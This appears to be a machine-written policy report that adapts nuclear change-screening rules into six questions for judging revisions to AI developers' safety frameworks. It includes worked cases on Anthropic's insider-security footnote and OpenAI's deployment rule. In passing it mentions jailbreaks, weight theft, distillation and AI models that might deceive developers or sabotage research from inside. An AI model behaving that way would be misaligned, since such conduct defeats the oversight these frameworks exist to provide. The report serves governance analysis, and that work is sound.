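# Screening questions for AI safety framework revisions, tested on the changes of 2024 to 2026

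## What safety frameworks promise and how they were revised from 2024 to 2026

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into practice that September. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had one by December 2025.

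These policies began as voluntary promises. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI handle such legal duties largely in separate documents, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, so each company still sets the terms of its older framework and can change them.

### Thresholds, tests, safeguards and the promise that joins them

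A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. No single exam directly measures what a person could do with the model's help, so the developer has to infer from tests whether the model has crossed the threshold.

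OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a close counterpart to this threshold, labelled High, and sets out the testing step by step. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI picks in advance a score that would suggest the model has the capability. The biological tests follow the making of a weapon through five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. They cover both the information a model gives and its ability to use tools, for instance to order precursor materials online. OpenAI aims to test a variant that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what a determined attacker might eventually extract. If the scores leave doubt, slower work can follow, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.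 OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw capabilities out.

A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a capable model. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and at the weapons threshold it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter than ASL-2. Separate models called classifiers screen for dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic commits to keeping them at least as robust as its first generation of classifiers. Some trusted users get exemptions, under access controls. Anthropic also attacks its own system to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse, and pays outsiders who find them. The other safeguards are security controls against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.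 Anyone who stole the weights could run a copy of the model without the classifiers.

An if-then promise links the threshold to the safeguards. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have the safeguards in place before taking some further step. OpenAI, for example, will not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach the next threshold, Critical, if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological agent. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough at that level, so it committed to halt further development until it had.

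Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has instead presented its own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to apply ASL-3 safeguards. It recommends that any leading developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but does not guarantee it.

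An if-then promise is valuable largely because the developer settles the consequence before it has a finished model, a launch date and a rival's announcement to think about. The promise loses some of that value if the developer can move the threshold or weaken the safeguard after seeing the test results. Developers keep the power to amend their frameworks. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks, but only nine had conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development.

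### Who may change a framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board of directors must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of the board, before approving them, but does not need the trust's consent. Anthropic must list the differences in a change log and publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect. The public may therefore first learn of a change on that day. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

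At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's safety framework and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) then decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework does not specify who may propose a change or set a deadline for publishing a new text. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a revision.

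Google DeepMind gives less detail on its website. It promises to keep developing the framework as it identifies new risks, and it lists the versions with their dates. But it doesn't say who proposes or approves revisions, and it gives no deadline for publishing them.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to notify outsiders of a change to its safety framework or let them comment on it. Each company chooses what checking, if any, happens before a change takes effect.

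### The versions

A revision is a new version of a framework and usually contains several changes. Anthropic's version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document that appear in the table. Risk Reports are public assessments of the dangers Anthropic's models pose and are due every three to six months. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of safety goals. Anthropic publicly grades itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. The "automated-research threshold" is Anthropic's capability threshold for AI that replaces its researchers or dramatically speeds up AI progress.

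| Developer and version | Date | Main content of the version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First text |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Introduces capability thresholds with matching safeguards; replaces fixed tests with an argued case that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the threshold for AI research in two |
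| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Amends a footnote on which insiders ASL-3 security must guard against |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; separates company plans from industry recommendations; introduces Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the automated-research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy does not require it |
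| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updates between Risk Reports |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again; alters the coverage, internal circulation and redaction rules of Risk Reports |
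| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | First text, with four levels of risk from low to critical |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | Keeps only the High and Critical levels; redraws the list of tracked capabilities; adds reports on safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First text |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommends security levels for its thresholds; adds an approach to models that deceive their developers |
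| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation; expands the treatment of misaligned models |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Point update to version 3.0 |

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's latest framework appears to be version 3.4. Google DeepMind's list of versions ended with 3.1 when it was last archived, in July. OpenAI was still applying version 2 on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by then, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it does not seem to have published a replacement since.

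Not every change requires a new version of the policy. For example, Anthropic removed a completed goal from its Roadmap on 19 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company also plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Why the revisions need sorting

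The three developers issued twelve revisions between October 2024 and July 2026, six of them within four and a half months of 2026. Twice in a row, Anthropic released a new version after 27 days. Each revision also contains several changes. Anthropic's change log has eleven headings for version 2.0, and OpenAI's has twelve items for version 2. Some changes in other versions correct terminology or typing errors, while others alter what the developer must do before it releases a model. A reviewer who gave every change equal attention would spend much of the time on trivial ones, but a reviewer who read only the large rewrites would miss the amended footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2, which concerns who might steal a model.

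Some revisions tightened a framework in some places and loosened it in others, so it doesn't help much to ask whether they made it stricter overall. In version 2.0, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development, but lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six. In version 3.4, it promised to disclose the existence of redactions in its public Risk Reports, but promised the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post by one outside reader, judged version 2 of OpenAI's framework better in its structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also called the safeguards against misalignment inadequate and criticized the sections on safeguards for generally specifying no level of assurance.

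A looser rule is not always worse. Anthropic said it lengthened its testing interval because the three-month schedule pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. That may well be right, but outsiders can weigh the argument only after they notice that the rule has changed.

Changes to a framework are harder to notice than they might seem, because the most convenient account of a revision comes from the company that made it. Anthropic does more than it has to to make its changes visible. Its version list (Anthropic, 2026) offers redlines, which mark up the differences between old and new text, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It offers none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest overhauls. The change-log entry for 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to a summary elsewhere, while the entry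 for 2.2 spends a full paragraph explaining an amended footnote. Anthropic also described version 3.1 in two different ways. Its website said that neither of two updates significantly changed the substance of the policy. The change log made much the same claim, but added that the new definition of the automated-research threshold involved "some substantive changes".

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a set of "targeted improvements". Four of the twelve items in the change log begin with the word "Clarify", and only one, "Deprioritize safety drills", begins with a verb that signals doing less of something. This needn't be deceptive, since anyone summarizing changes has to choose what to stress, but readers who rely on the change log also rely on those choices.

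Screening questions, a tool from nuclear regulation, can help with this kind of sorting. A reviewer asks a short yes-or-no question about each change, meaning one alteration to one duty, threshold, test or procedure. The answer determines whether the change needs fuller review before it takes effect, not whether the change is good.

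## Six screening questions and the rules for scoring past changes

### How a nuclear plant screens its changes

The tool comes from a US regulation, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59). The regulation lets the operator of a licensed reactor make many changes to the plant and its procedures without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It dates from 1962, and the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) gave it most of its current form.

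The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out the steps in *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a late draft of guidance that the NRC later endorsed. The operator's engineers first check that a change is safe and will work. They then check whether a more specific regulation covers it, as one does for security plans, and whether it would alter the operating limits in the licence, which always requires the NRC's approval. Next, they screen the change by asking whether it would harm a function that the plant's safety analysis relies on, the way staff carry out that function, or the calculation showing that it works. If it would, the operator must write an evaluation of the change against eight criteria; otherwise, the operator can go ahead.

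The eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, lists the eight criteria. Four cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident the operator has already analysed, or the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important equipment. Two more cover accidents of a new type and malfunctions with a new result. Another covers changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last covers departures from the methods the operator used to show that the plant was safe.

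If a change meets any of the criteria, the operator must obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before making the change. If it meets none, the operator may proceed but must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Screening takes some care because a change that looks like a staffing matter can affect a plant's safety analysis. In one of the Institute's examples, a plant wants to move from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, so staff will make their mid-shift rounds every six hours instead of every four. The change needs an evaluation because the plant's safety analysis assumes that a certain kind of pipe break will go unnoticed for four hours, until someone finds it on those rounds.

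The Institute describes the rule as "a threshold for regulatory review". The operator concludes that a change is safe before screening starts, and the rule then determines whether that conclusion is enough or the NRC has to review the change too. People in the industry used to confuse a finding that the NRC had to approve a change with a finding about its safety. Before 1999 the rule said that a change meeting its criteria involved an "unreviewed safety question", and the NRC dropped the phrase because it blurred that difference. A flag on a change to an AI developer's framework, meaning a yes to a screening question, is similarly easy to misread as a finding about safety.

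Flagging too many changes also does harm. The old rule applied whenever the probability of an accident "may be increased", however slightly. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, operators prepared amendment requests for many changes that hardly affected the plant, and they withdrew some beneficial changes because the process was burdensome. The 1999 version allows minimal increases, and the Institute's draft counts a rise of up to 10% in an accident's frequency as minimal. The NRC may soon loosen the rule further. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July proposal to let operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. The proposal would also let operators with an acceptable programme for verifying their methods change some methods of analysis without the NRC review now required.

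### Where the analogy weakens

A reactor's baseline is its licensed safety analysis. The operator submits a final safety analysis report and has to keep it up to date. The report describes the plant's systems, how each must perform, and the calculations showing that the plant could withstand particular accidents. This gives the operator something fairly solid to compare a change with. In another of the Institute's examples, the reactor's containment has a pressure limit of 50 pounds per square inch (psi), and the calculated peak in an accident is 45. If a revised calculation puts the peak at 48, the margin has clearly shrunk, from 5 psi to 2.

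For safety frameworks, no regulator has licensed a comparable analysis of how often a model would help someone build a weapon or how many people would die as a result, so nobody can check whether a change raises either figure by more than a minimal amount. The best available baseline is the previous version of the framework, which is mostly a set of promises. A reader who compares it with the new version can see that the developer now promises less, but not how much danger that adds.

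AI safety frameworks also have no real counterpart to the licence amendment. A nuclear operator whose change meets a criterion has to wait for the NRC to approve it. A flagged change to a framework could go to the company's board, an outside assessor or a panel set up for the purpose, but under current frameworks the fuller review would have only as much power as the developer gave it.

### The six questions

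The questions below adapt the screening step to safety frameworks and do not use the eight criteria. The questions and the scores based on them are this report's own application of the nuclear idea, and neither the NRC nor any AI developer has endorsed them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Name | Question | A change that would get a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards | Is a required safeguard weaker, aimed at fewer attackers, or dropped? | Classifiers must still screen users' requests but no longer the model's answers |
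| 2. Triggers | Could a model that met a threshold before now meet it later or never? | The threshold used to be helping people with a science degree to build a weapon, and is now helping people with no training at all |
| 3. Margin | Does the gap between the point of action and the point of danger shrink? | The developer must act when a model scores 70% on a test, where it used to act at 50%, and it still puts the danger at 80% |
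| 4. Detection | Is testing rarer, less thorough, or applied to fewer models? | Models that only employees use no longer need testing |
| 5. Force | Does a duty become an aim, or depend on what others do? | "We will" becomes "we will try to" |
| 6. Oversight | Does it alter who decides, who checks, or who sees the evidence? | The chief executive takes over a decision from the board |

One change can get a yes on several questions, but most changes should have one question that fits best. The boundaries between questions matter because a different outside criticism would support a yes on each.

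Safeguards and Triggers are easy to confuse because both kinds of change can leave the same model with less protection. Suppose a framework requires classifiers on any model that can help a science graduate build a weapon. The developer could release such a model without classifiers by dropping the requirement, or by raising the threshold until the model no longer reaches it. Dropping the requirement gets a yes on Safeguards because it changes what the developer must do once a model is dangerous enough. Raising the threshold gets a yes on Triggers because it changes when the requirement applies.

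Triggers and Margin both concern when the developer has to act. A change belongs under Triggers if it alters the definition of the dangerous ability, and under Margin if it keeps that definition but alters how far ahead of that ability the developer must act. Developers have reason to act early because their tests are imprecise and a model can improve after testing. In the table's example, the gap falls from 30 points to 10 while the definition of a dangerous model stays the same.

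Less frequent testing counts under Detection, although it also loosely reduces the margin by giving a model longer to improve between tests. Margin covers the distance the framework sets between the point at which the developer must act and the point of danger, while Detection covers how often and how well the developer tests its models. The plant that lengthened its rounds from four hours to six weakened its detection but kept the same pressure limits.

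Detection can in turn look like Oversight when outsiders are involved. If an outside laboratory stops running some of the tests on a model, the change falls under Detection because testing has become less thorough. If the laboratory never ran tests but used to read the developer's test report and no longer does, the change falls under Oversight, because the developer knows as much about the model as before but fewer people can check its conclusions.

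Force is most likely to be confused with Safeguards. In an example from the nuclear guidance, a plant keeps a valve locked shut and proposes to remove the lock. Staff would still keep the valve shut, but only a procedure would stop anyone from opening it. The Institute treats this as a change that needs an evaluation, even though the valve does the same job in the same position. Likewise, the answer on Force is yes if a framework describes the same safeguard as before but binds the developer to it less firmly. If the framework describes a lesser safeguard and the developer is just as bound to provide it, the answer is yes on Safeguards and no on Force.

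The oversight question differs from the others in two ways. First, it gets a yes whether the change makes oversight stricter or looser, so adding a reviewer counts even if nobody leaves. It is often hard to tell from a text whether a new arrangement of people will be stricter, so it is reasonable to ask for a review either way, though this will probably produce some false alarms. Second, the question departs from the nuclear model. Under the Institute's guidance, a plant doesn't need an evaluation to let someone other than the shift supervisor authorize releases of radioactive liquid, because the safety analysis doesn't depend on who authorizes them. Separate quality-assurance rules govern administrative procedures, and the NRC oversees the whole arrangement. AI safety frameworks depend much more on the judgement of a few people at the company, so it matters more who they are.

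### Rules for scoring

Applying the questions to developers' past changes requires some rules. Several are modeled on the NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), which sets out how the agency's inspectors should check an operator's screening.

1. Score single changes. The NRC wants each change reviewed separately, so that an operator can't use a change that adds caution to shield another one from review. Nor can a benefit under one criterion offset a harm under another. The exception is for changes that depend on each other, such as a bigger pump and the extra cooling it needs. For a framework, a new term and the sentences that adopt it count as one change, but a new threshold and a longer testing interval count as two, even if they arrive in the same revision.

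2. Compare the new text with the version it replaced. Nuclear operators do much the same. Their baseline includes every change they have made since they last filed the safety report. A comparison with some older version would blame a revision for things that an earlier one did.

3. Read the full text of both versions, not just the change log. The NRC gives its inspectors a similar warning about shortcuts. An operator that screens a change by searching the safety report for the name of a component may miss its indirect effects on other equipment.

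4. Use only what was known on the effective date. That includes both texts, the developer's stated reasons and whatever else was public by then. A later accident or a later model can't turn a no into a yes, since a reviewer at the time could not have known about it.

5. Answer yes, no or unclear. In live use an unclear answer should probably send a change to fuller review, since the NRC requires an evaluation whenever the operator can't rule out an adverse effect. The scoring here is harsher. Only a yes counts as a flag, so an unclear answer on a change that deserved review is a miss unless another question flagged it. Otherwise a vaguely worded question would get credit for being vague.

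6. Only then look at the reference judgement. This is the outside evidence on whether the change deserved review, meaning an independent assessor's criticism or the developer's own admission that it loosened a duty. Such evidence often appears after the effective date, which is fine, because it plays no part in the answers.

A flag is a hit if the reference judgement supports it and a false alarm if it does not. A miss is a change that deserved a flag but got none. When the six questions are scored as a set, each change counts once, however many questions flagged it. When a single question is scored, the criticism or admission must concern that question's subject.

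The count excludes changes that have no reference judgement because no outsider assessed them and the developer admitted nothing. A missing assessment may only mean that assessors lacked time, so it isn't evidence for or against a change. Excluding these changes makes the questions look somewhat more accurate than they are, since a needless flag on an obscure change never counts as a false alarm.

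Two figures summarize the results:

Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

Share of flags that were right = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Suppose that 8 of 20 changes deserved review, and that the questions flag 10 changes, including 6 of those 8. That gives 6 hits, 2 misses and 4 false alarms, so the hit rate (recall) is 75% and the share of flags that were right (precision) is 60%. Flagging all 20 changes would raise the hit rate to 100% but lower the share of correct flags to 40%, so the two figures should be read together. Both may overstate how well the questions work, because the questions were written after the changes and could fit them too closely.

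### A worked case: insiders in Anthropic's version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework suits a first demonstration because almost the only change is to one footnote. The footnote is in the ASL-3 Security Standard, the part of ASL-3 that protects a model's weights from theft. The main text lists the attackers whom Anthropic must be highly protected against, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and "internal employees". The list excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with the resources of a state. It is the same in versions 2.1 and 2.2. The footnote qualifies the words "internal employees".

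Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) promises robust controls against "most insider risk" and excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", presumably very capable employees acting for a government. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises such controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

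The new footnote also defines sophisticated and basic insiders by their access, regardless of skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has "persistent access" to systems that process model weights or "can request time-limited access" to them. Everyone else is a basic insider. An employee of ordinary ability who can request an hour on such a system therefore counts as sophisticated, and ASL-3 security no longer has to stop that employee from stealing the model. The note on Anthropic's website calls the whole change "a minor revision", and neither the note nor the change log gives these definitions.

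Anthropic had published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024. Under those plans, employees would no longer have standing high-privilege access to the weights. They would get temporary access instead, after giving a written reason and getting a colleague's approval. Controls like these would make theft harder. But an employee who can request this access is a sophisticated insider under the new footnote, so the commitment no longer covers the people the controls would mainly restrain.

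Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that call for ASL-3 security. For help with known chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its protections. It argued that a jailbreak that works on everything is more likely to lead to this than theft, and that relatively few employees could steal the model. For models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company mainly feared that the AI would sabotage its work from the inside, which doesn't require theft.

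Outside critics found this unconvincing. They pointed out that Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could get access, or what it means for a system to "process" weights. On a natural reading, the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. Outside hackers also commonly break in through employees' accounts, so it is unclear how Anthropic could be highly protected against organized cybercrime while leaving those accounts out of its insider controls. On AI research, the critics argued that a less careful rival would have reason to steal a model able to replace junior researchers, since it could use the model to speed up its own work. They also disliked the timing, because Anthropic announced about a week later that it was activating its ASL-3 protections.

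Anthropic's argument about weapons is the stronger of its two, and at least one of the critics had some sympathy for it. But it depends on a thief keeping the model private, since one stolen copy posted online would give large numbers of people the unguarded access that Anthropic was worried about. The argument about AI research addresses sabotage and barely covers what a rival could do with the weights. A scorer doesn't have to settle any of this, because the questions cover only how the new text changes the old duty.

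| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Yes | ASL-3 security must now stop fewer kinds of attacker |
| Triggers | No | The capability thresholds are the same, so the same models need ASL-3 security as before |
| Margin | No | Anthropic must still act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it can't show that the model is sufficiently far below it |
| Detection | No | Full testing is still due after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements |
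| Force | No | Anthropic still says that it "will implement robust controls" |
| Oversight | No | The same people assess the safeguards and approve them |

Margin and Force are the answers most open to argument. The Margin question concerns how early Anthropic has to act, which the footnote doesn't change, although weaker security does mean a smaller margin of safety in the everyday sense. For Force, the last sentence of the footnote has become a little vaguer. Anthropic used to commit to improving its insider protections as part of its preparations for ASL-4, and now commits to doing so as it prepares for "higher security levels". This is still a commitment, so the answer stays no.

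One yes is enough to flag the change. The reference judgement supports the flag on both grounds, since critics objected to the narrower protection and Anthropic acknowledges in its change log that the policy previously excluded a smaller group. The change therefore counts as a hit for the Safeguards question and for the full set.

A reviewer who had read only the change log would also have answered yes, but without the definitions would have had little idea how many people the exclusion might cover. The full text doesn't give a number either, so a fuller review before 14 May could sensibly have started by asking Anthropic for one.

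## Question 1: is a required safeguard weaker or gone?

The insider footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 was easy to score on this question because it narrowed a duty that both texts described. Changes that replace one kind of requirement with another are harder to score. Anthropic made a large change of this kind in version 2.0, when it mostly stopped listing the controls ASL-3 required and instead described what they had to achieve. OpenAI later made a similar change to its rule on which models it could deploy.

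### Anthropic's controls become outcomes

In version 1.0, Anthropic had one group of ASL-3 measures against misuse of a deployed model and another against theft of its weights. Version 2.0 has both groups, but Anthropic rewrote nearly everything in them. The table gives examples. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
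| Red-teaming | World-class experts must fail to get help that significantly enables a catastrophe; Anthropic expects this to take "at least many dozens of hours" per topic | Realistic attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get such help consistently; no hours given |
| Logs | Anthropic or its customer keeps inputs and outputs for "at least 30 days" | "Any necessary retention of logs" |
| New jailbreaks | Anthropic patches them promptly, for example in half the time in which catastrophic harm could occur | Anthropic fixes them "promptly enough" that attackers gain no meaningful help |
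| Access to weights | Staff work through managed interfaces and cannot download the weights directly | Anthropic expects its controls to include minimizing and monitoring access |
| Queries | Each set of credentials has a limit on its number of queries | No mention |

Many things that Anthropic had to do under version 1.0 became examples of what it expected to do under version 2.0. But version 1.0 was only partly a checklist. Its red-teaming rule already required an outcome, and Anthropic described its security measures as "themes" that previewed a fuller list to come. Version 2.0 also kept some specifics and added others. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security and related work, and promised to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

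### Whether an outcome is weaker than a list

A company can implement every control on a list and still fail to stop an attacker. Thirty days of logs, for instance, might reveal little about someone who spread a weapons project over six months. Version 2.0 requires Anthropic to write a report arguing that its safeguards work against realistic attackers, and to restrict deployment and further scaling if it can't make that case. This puts more of the burden of proof on the company than a list of controls would.

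Lists also go out of date. When Anthropic announced version 2.0, it argued that rapid progress made it hard to anticipate which safety measures would suit future systems. It also said its first year under the policy had shown a need for more flexibility. The second argument is less persuasive here, because the lapses Anthropic described were mostly about testing, such as a set of evaluations that finished three days late. They may be a reason to loosen a testing schedule, but they give little reason to loosen safeguards.

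Outcome standards can be strict. The pressure limit on a reactor's containment leaves engineers some choice about how to meet it, but it is a number they can check by calculation. Anthropic's standard depends on phrases like "highly unlikely" and "consistently". In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic explains that it deliberately set no red-teaming hours or pass mark, because the right mark depends on other things, such as how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks. That is a fair reason, but anyone checking the result has no figure to compare it with.

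An auditor checking whether Anthropic was complying with version 1.0 could ask to see a log from 25 days ago, and if Anthropic had deleted it, Anthropic would be in breach. To check compliance with version 2.0, the auditor would need Anthropic's account of the likely attackers, the results of its red-teaming and a view on how much help is too much, so two competent auditors could easily disagree.

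A commenter on the announcement complained more broadly that "practically nothing is predefined", including the safeguards. Another reader replied that version 1.0 hadn't fully specified its evaluations in advance either, and that the commenter had misread the chief executive's role in judging capabilities. The commenter conceded both points but not the one about safeguards, and still thought the policy's if-then promises had become much weaker.

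The complaint needs some qualification, since the public couldn't check most of the old controls either. Logs and access systems are inside the company. Version 2.0 mainly removed a way for an auditor or an employee with inside access to show that Anthropic had broken a particular promise. This seems a real loss, even if the safeguards themselves improved.

So "weaker" could mean that a safeguard protects people less, or that it commits the developer to less that anyone can verify. A comparison of two texts often can't settle whether people are less protected. A careful scorer who used the question as first worded would therefore have to answer "unclear" on version 2.0. To get a definite answer, the question has to ask about something the two texts can settle:

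*Could the developer now omit or relax a specific control, limit or pass mark that the old text required, without the new text naming a substitute at least as strict?*

A requirement is specific if someone with access to the company could tell whether the developer had met it. A named class of attacker counts as a limit, so the new wording still covers a safeguard narrowed to fewer attackers. The substitute must also be specific. Calling it "robust" would not be enough, but requiring a minimum outcome might be. Anthropic's promise about classifiers in version 3.4 sets such a minimum, since an auditor could test the current classifiers and the first generation against the same attacks and compare the results.

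Under this wording, the answer is yes for the move from controls to outcomes. Anthropic could delete its logs after a week and still comply if it judged that it no longer needed them.

A drawback of the new wording is that it will also flag a developer that replaces an outdated control with a better one but describes the replacement only in general terms. Too many such flags would recreate the problem that nuclear operators had before 1999. A developer can avoid most of them, though, by keeping the old control as a minimum until it can describe the new one precisely. The new wording was designed to fit version 2.0, so a correct answer there is only weak evidence in its favour.

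### Narrower changes in the same version

Version 2.0 also narrowed the list of attackers that the standard covers. Under version 1.0, Anthropic promised that states could not steal the weights of an ASL-3 model "without significant expense". Version 2.0 excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. (Version 1.0 had already left the ten or so best-resourced groups outside government out of its definition of non-state attackers.) Anthropic argued that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This argument makes some sense for weapons that a state can already build, but less for a model that speeds up AI research. Anthropic said that it expected such models to need protection against states as well. The answer is yes on either wording of the question, since the standard now covers fewer attackers.

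It is less certain whether another safeguard, at the lower ASL-2 level, was removed. Version 1.0 called for monitoring of "scaled abuse", in which someone extracts details of a model by sending it many prompts. Anthropic's example was distillation, or training a second model on the first one's answers, which can copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. Version 2.0's summary of ASL-2 security mentions supplier reviews, physical security and secure design but not this monitoring, which suggests that Anthropic dropped it. However, the full standard may still include the requirement, so the answer is "unclear".

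If Anthropic did drop the duty, the change would also affect models above ASL-2, because the levels in version 1.0 were cumulative and a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards needed the ASL-2 ones too. The change would matter more for those models. ASL-2 models, by Anthropic's definition, don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe, so a distilled copy of one would mostly be a commercial loss. The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.0 is about theft of weights, but a model can be distilled without access to its weights. The limit on queries, which would have slowed distillation, is also gone.

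Version 2.0 lets Anthropic give trusted users a version of a model with reduced safeguards. Version 1.0 had a similar provision, called tiered access, under which a small group of vetted users could get a model with dangerous capabilities if they had a beneficial purpose that could not be separated from those capabilities. Anthropic also had to be able to grant the access safely and with enough oversight. The example was a cancer researcher who needed biological knowledge that could also do harm.

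Under version 2.0, Anthropic writes its own criteria for which users qualify for an exemption from its usual safeguards, and it must show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, give "equivalent levels of assurance". That is a stricter test of the replacement controls than version 1.0 had. But a user no longer has to need the dangerous capability, so Anthropic could exempt more people. It could have adopted the stricter test without widening the exemption, so these count as two changes, and the answer to Question 1 is yes for the wider exemption.

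### OpenAI's deployment rule

The rule in OpenAI's first framework looks much firmer. OpenAI (2023) rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, first without safeguards and then with them. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards. In biology, for example, a medium model could help experts to make a known weapon, while a high one could help anyone who had basic training, such as an introductory university course, to make one. OpenAI planned to find the second score by repeating the tests on the safeguarded model, under the worst conditions it knew of.

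In version 2, OpenAI removed the low and medium levels and stopped using the second score. Whether OpenAI can deploy a model that reaches the High threshold now depends on the "sufficiently minimize" test. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are enough for that launch. An appendix lists possible safeguards and tests, but OpenAI calls them illustrative and warns against treating them as a checklist.

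Suppose testers find a jailbreak that reliably gets weapons advice out of a safeguarded model. Under the old rule, the model would probably still score high, and OpenAI could not release it. Under the new rule, the Safety Advisory Group could consider that monitors would catch the user within the hour and close the account, and could recommend release.

That recommendation might well be right. OpenAI called its old method of rerunning the capability tests "flawed" and said it was moving to a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. In the change log, OpenAI doesn't explain the flaw, but two problems seem likely. A test score doesn't measure safeguards that work outside the model, like identity checks. A model could also score low because it refused the test questions, and then answer them under a jailbreak that the testers hadn't tried. So the new approach may be stricter in some cases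 and more lenient in others. OpenAI had also described its old risk levels as speculative, so the ceiling was probably less firm than it looked.

The original wording of the question would again give "unclear". The new wording gives a yes, because the framework used to contain a pass mark and no longer does. OpenAI still sets pass marks for individual safeguards, but it chooses them for each deployment rather than stating them in the framework. The outside reader made much the same point when complaining about missing levels of assurance in version 2, so the flag is a hit.

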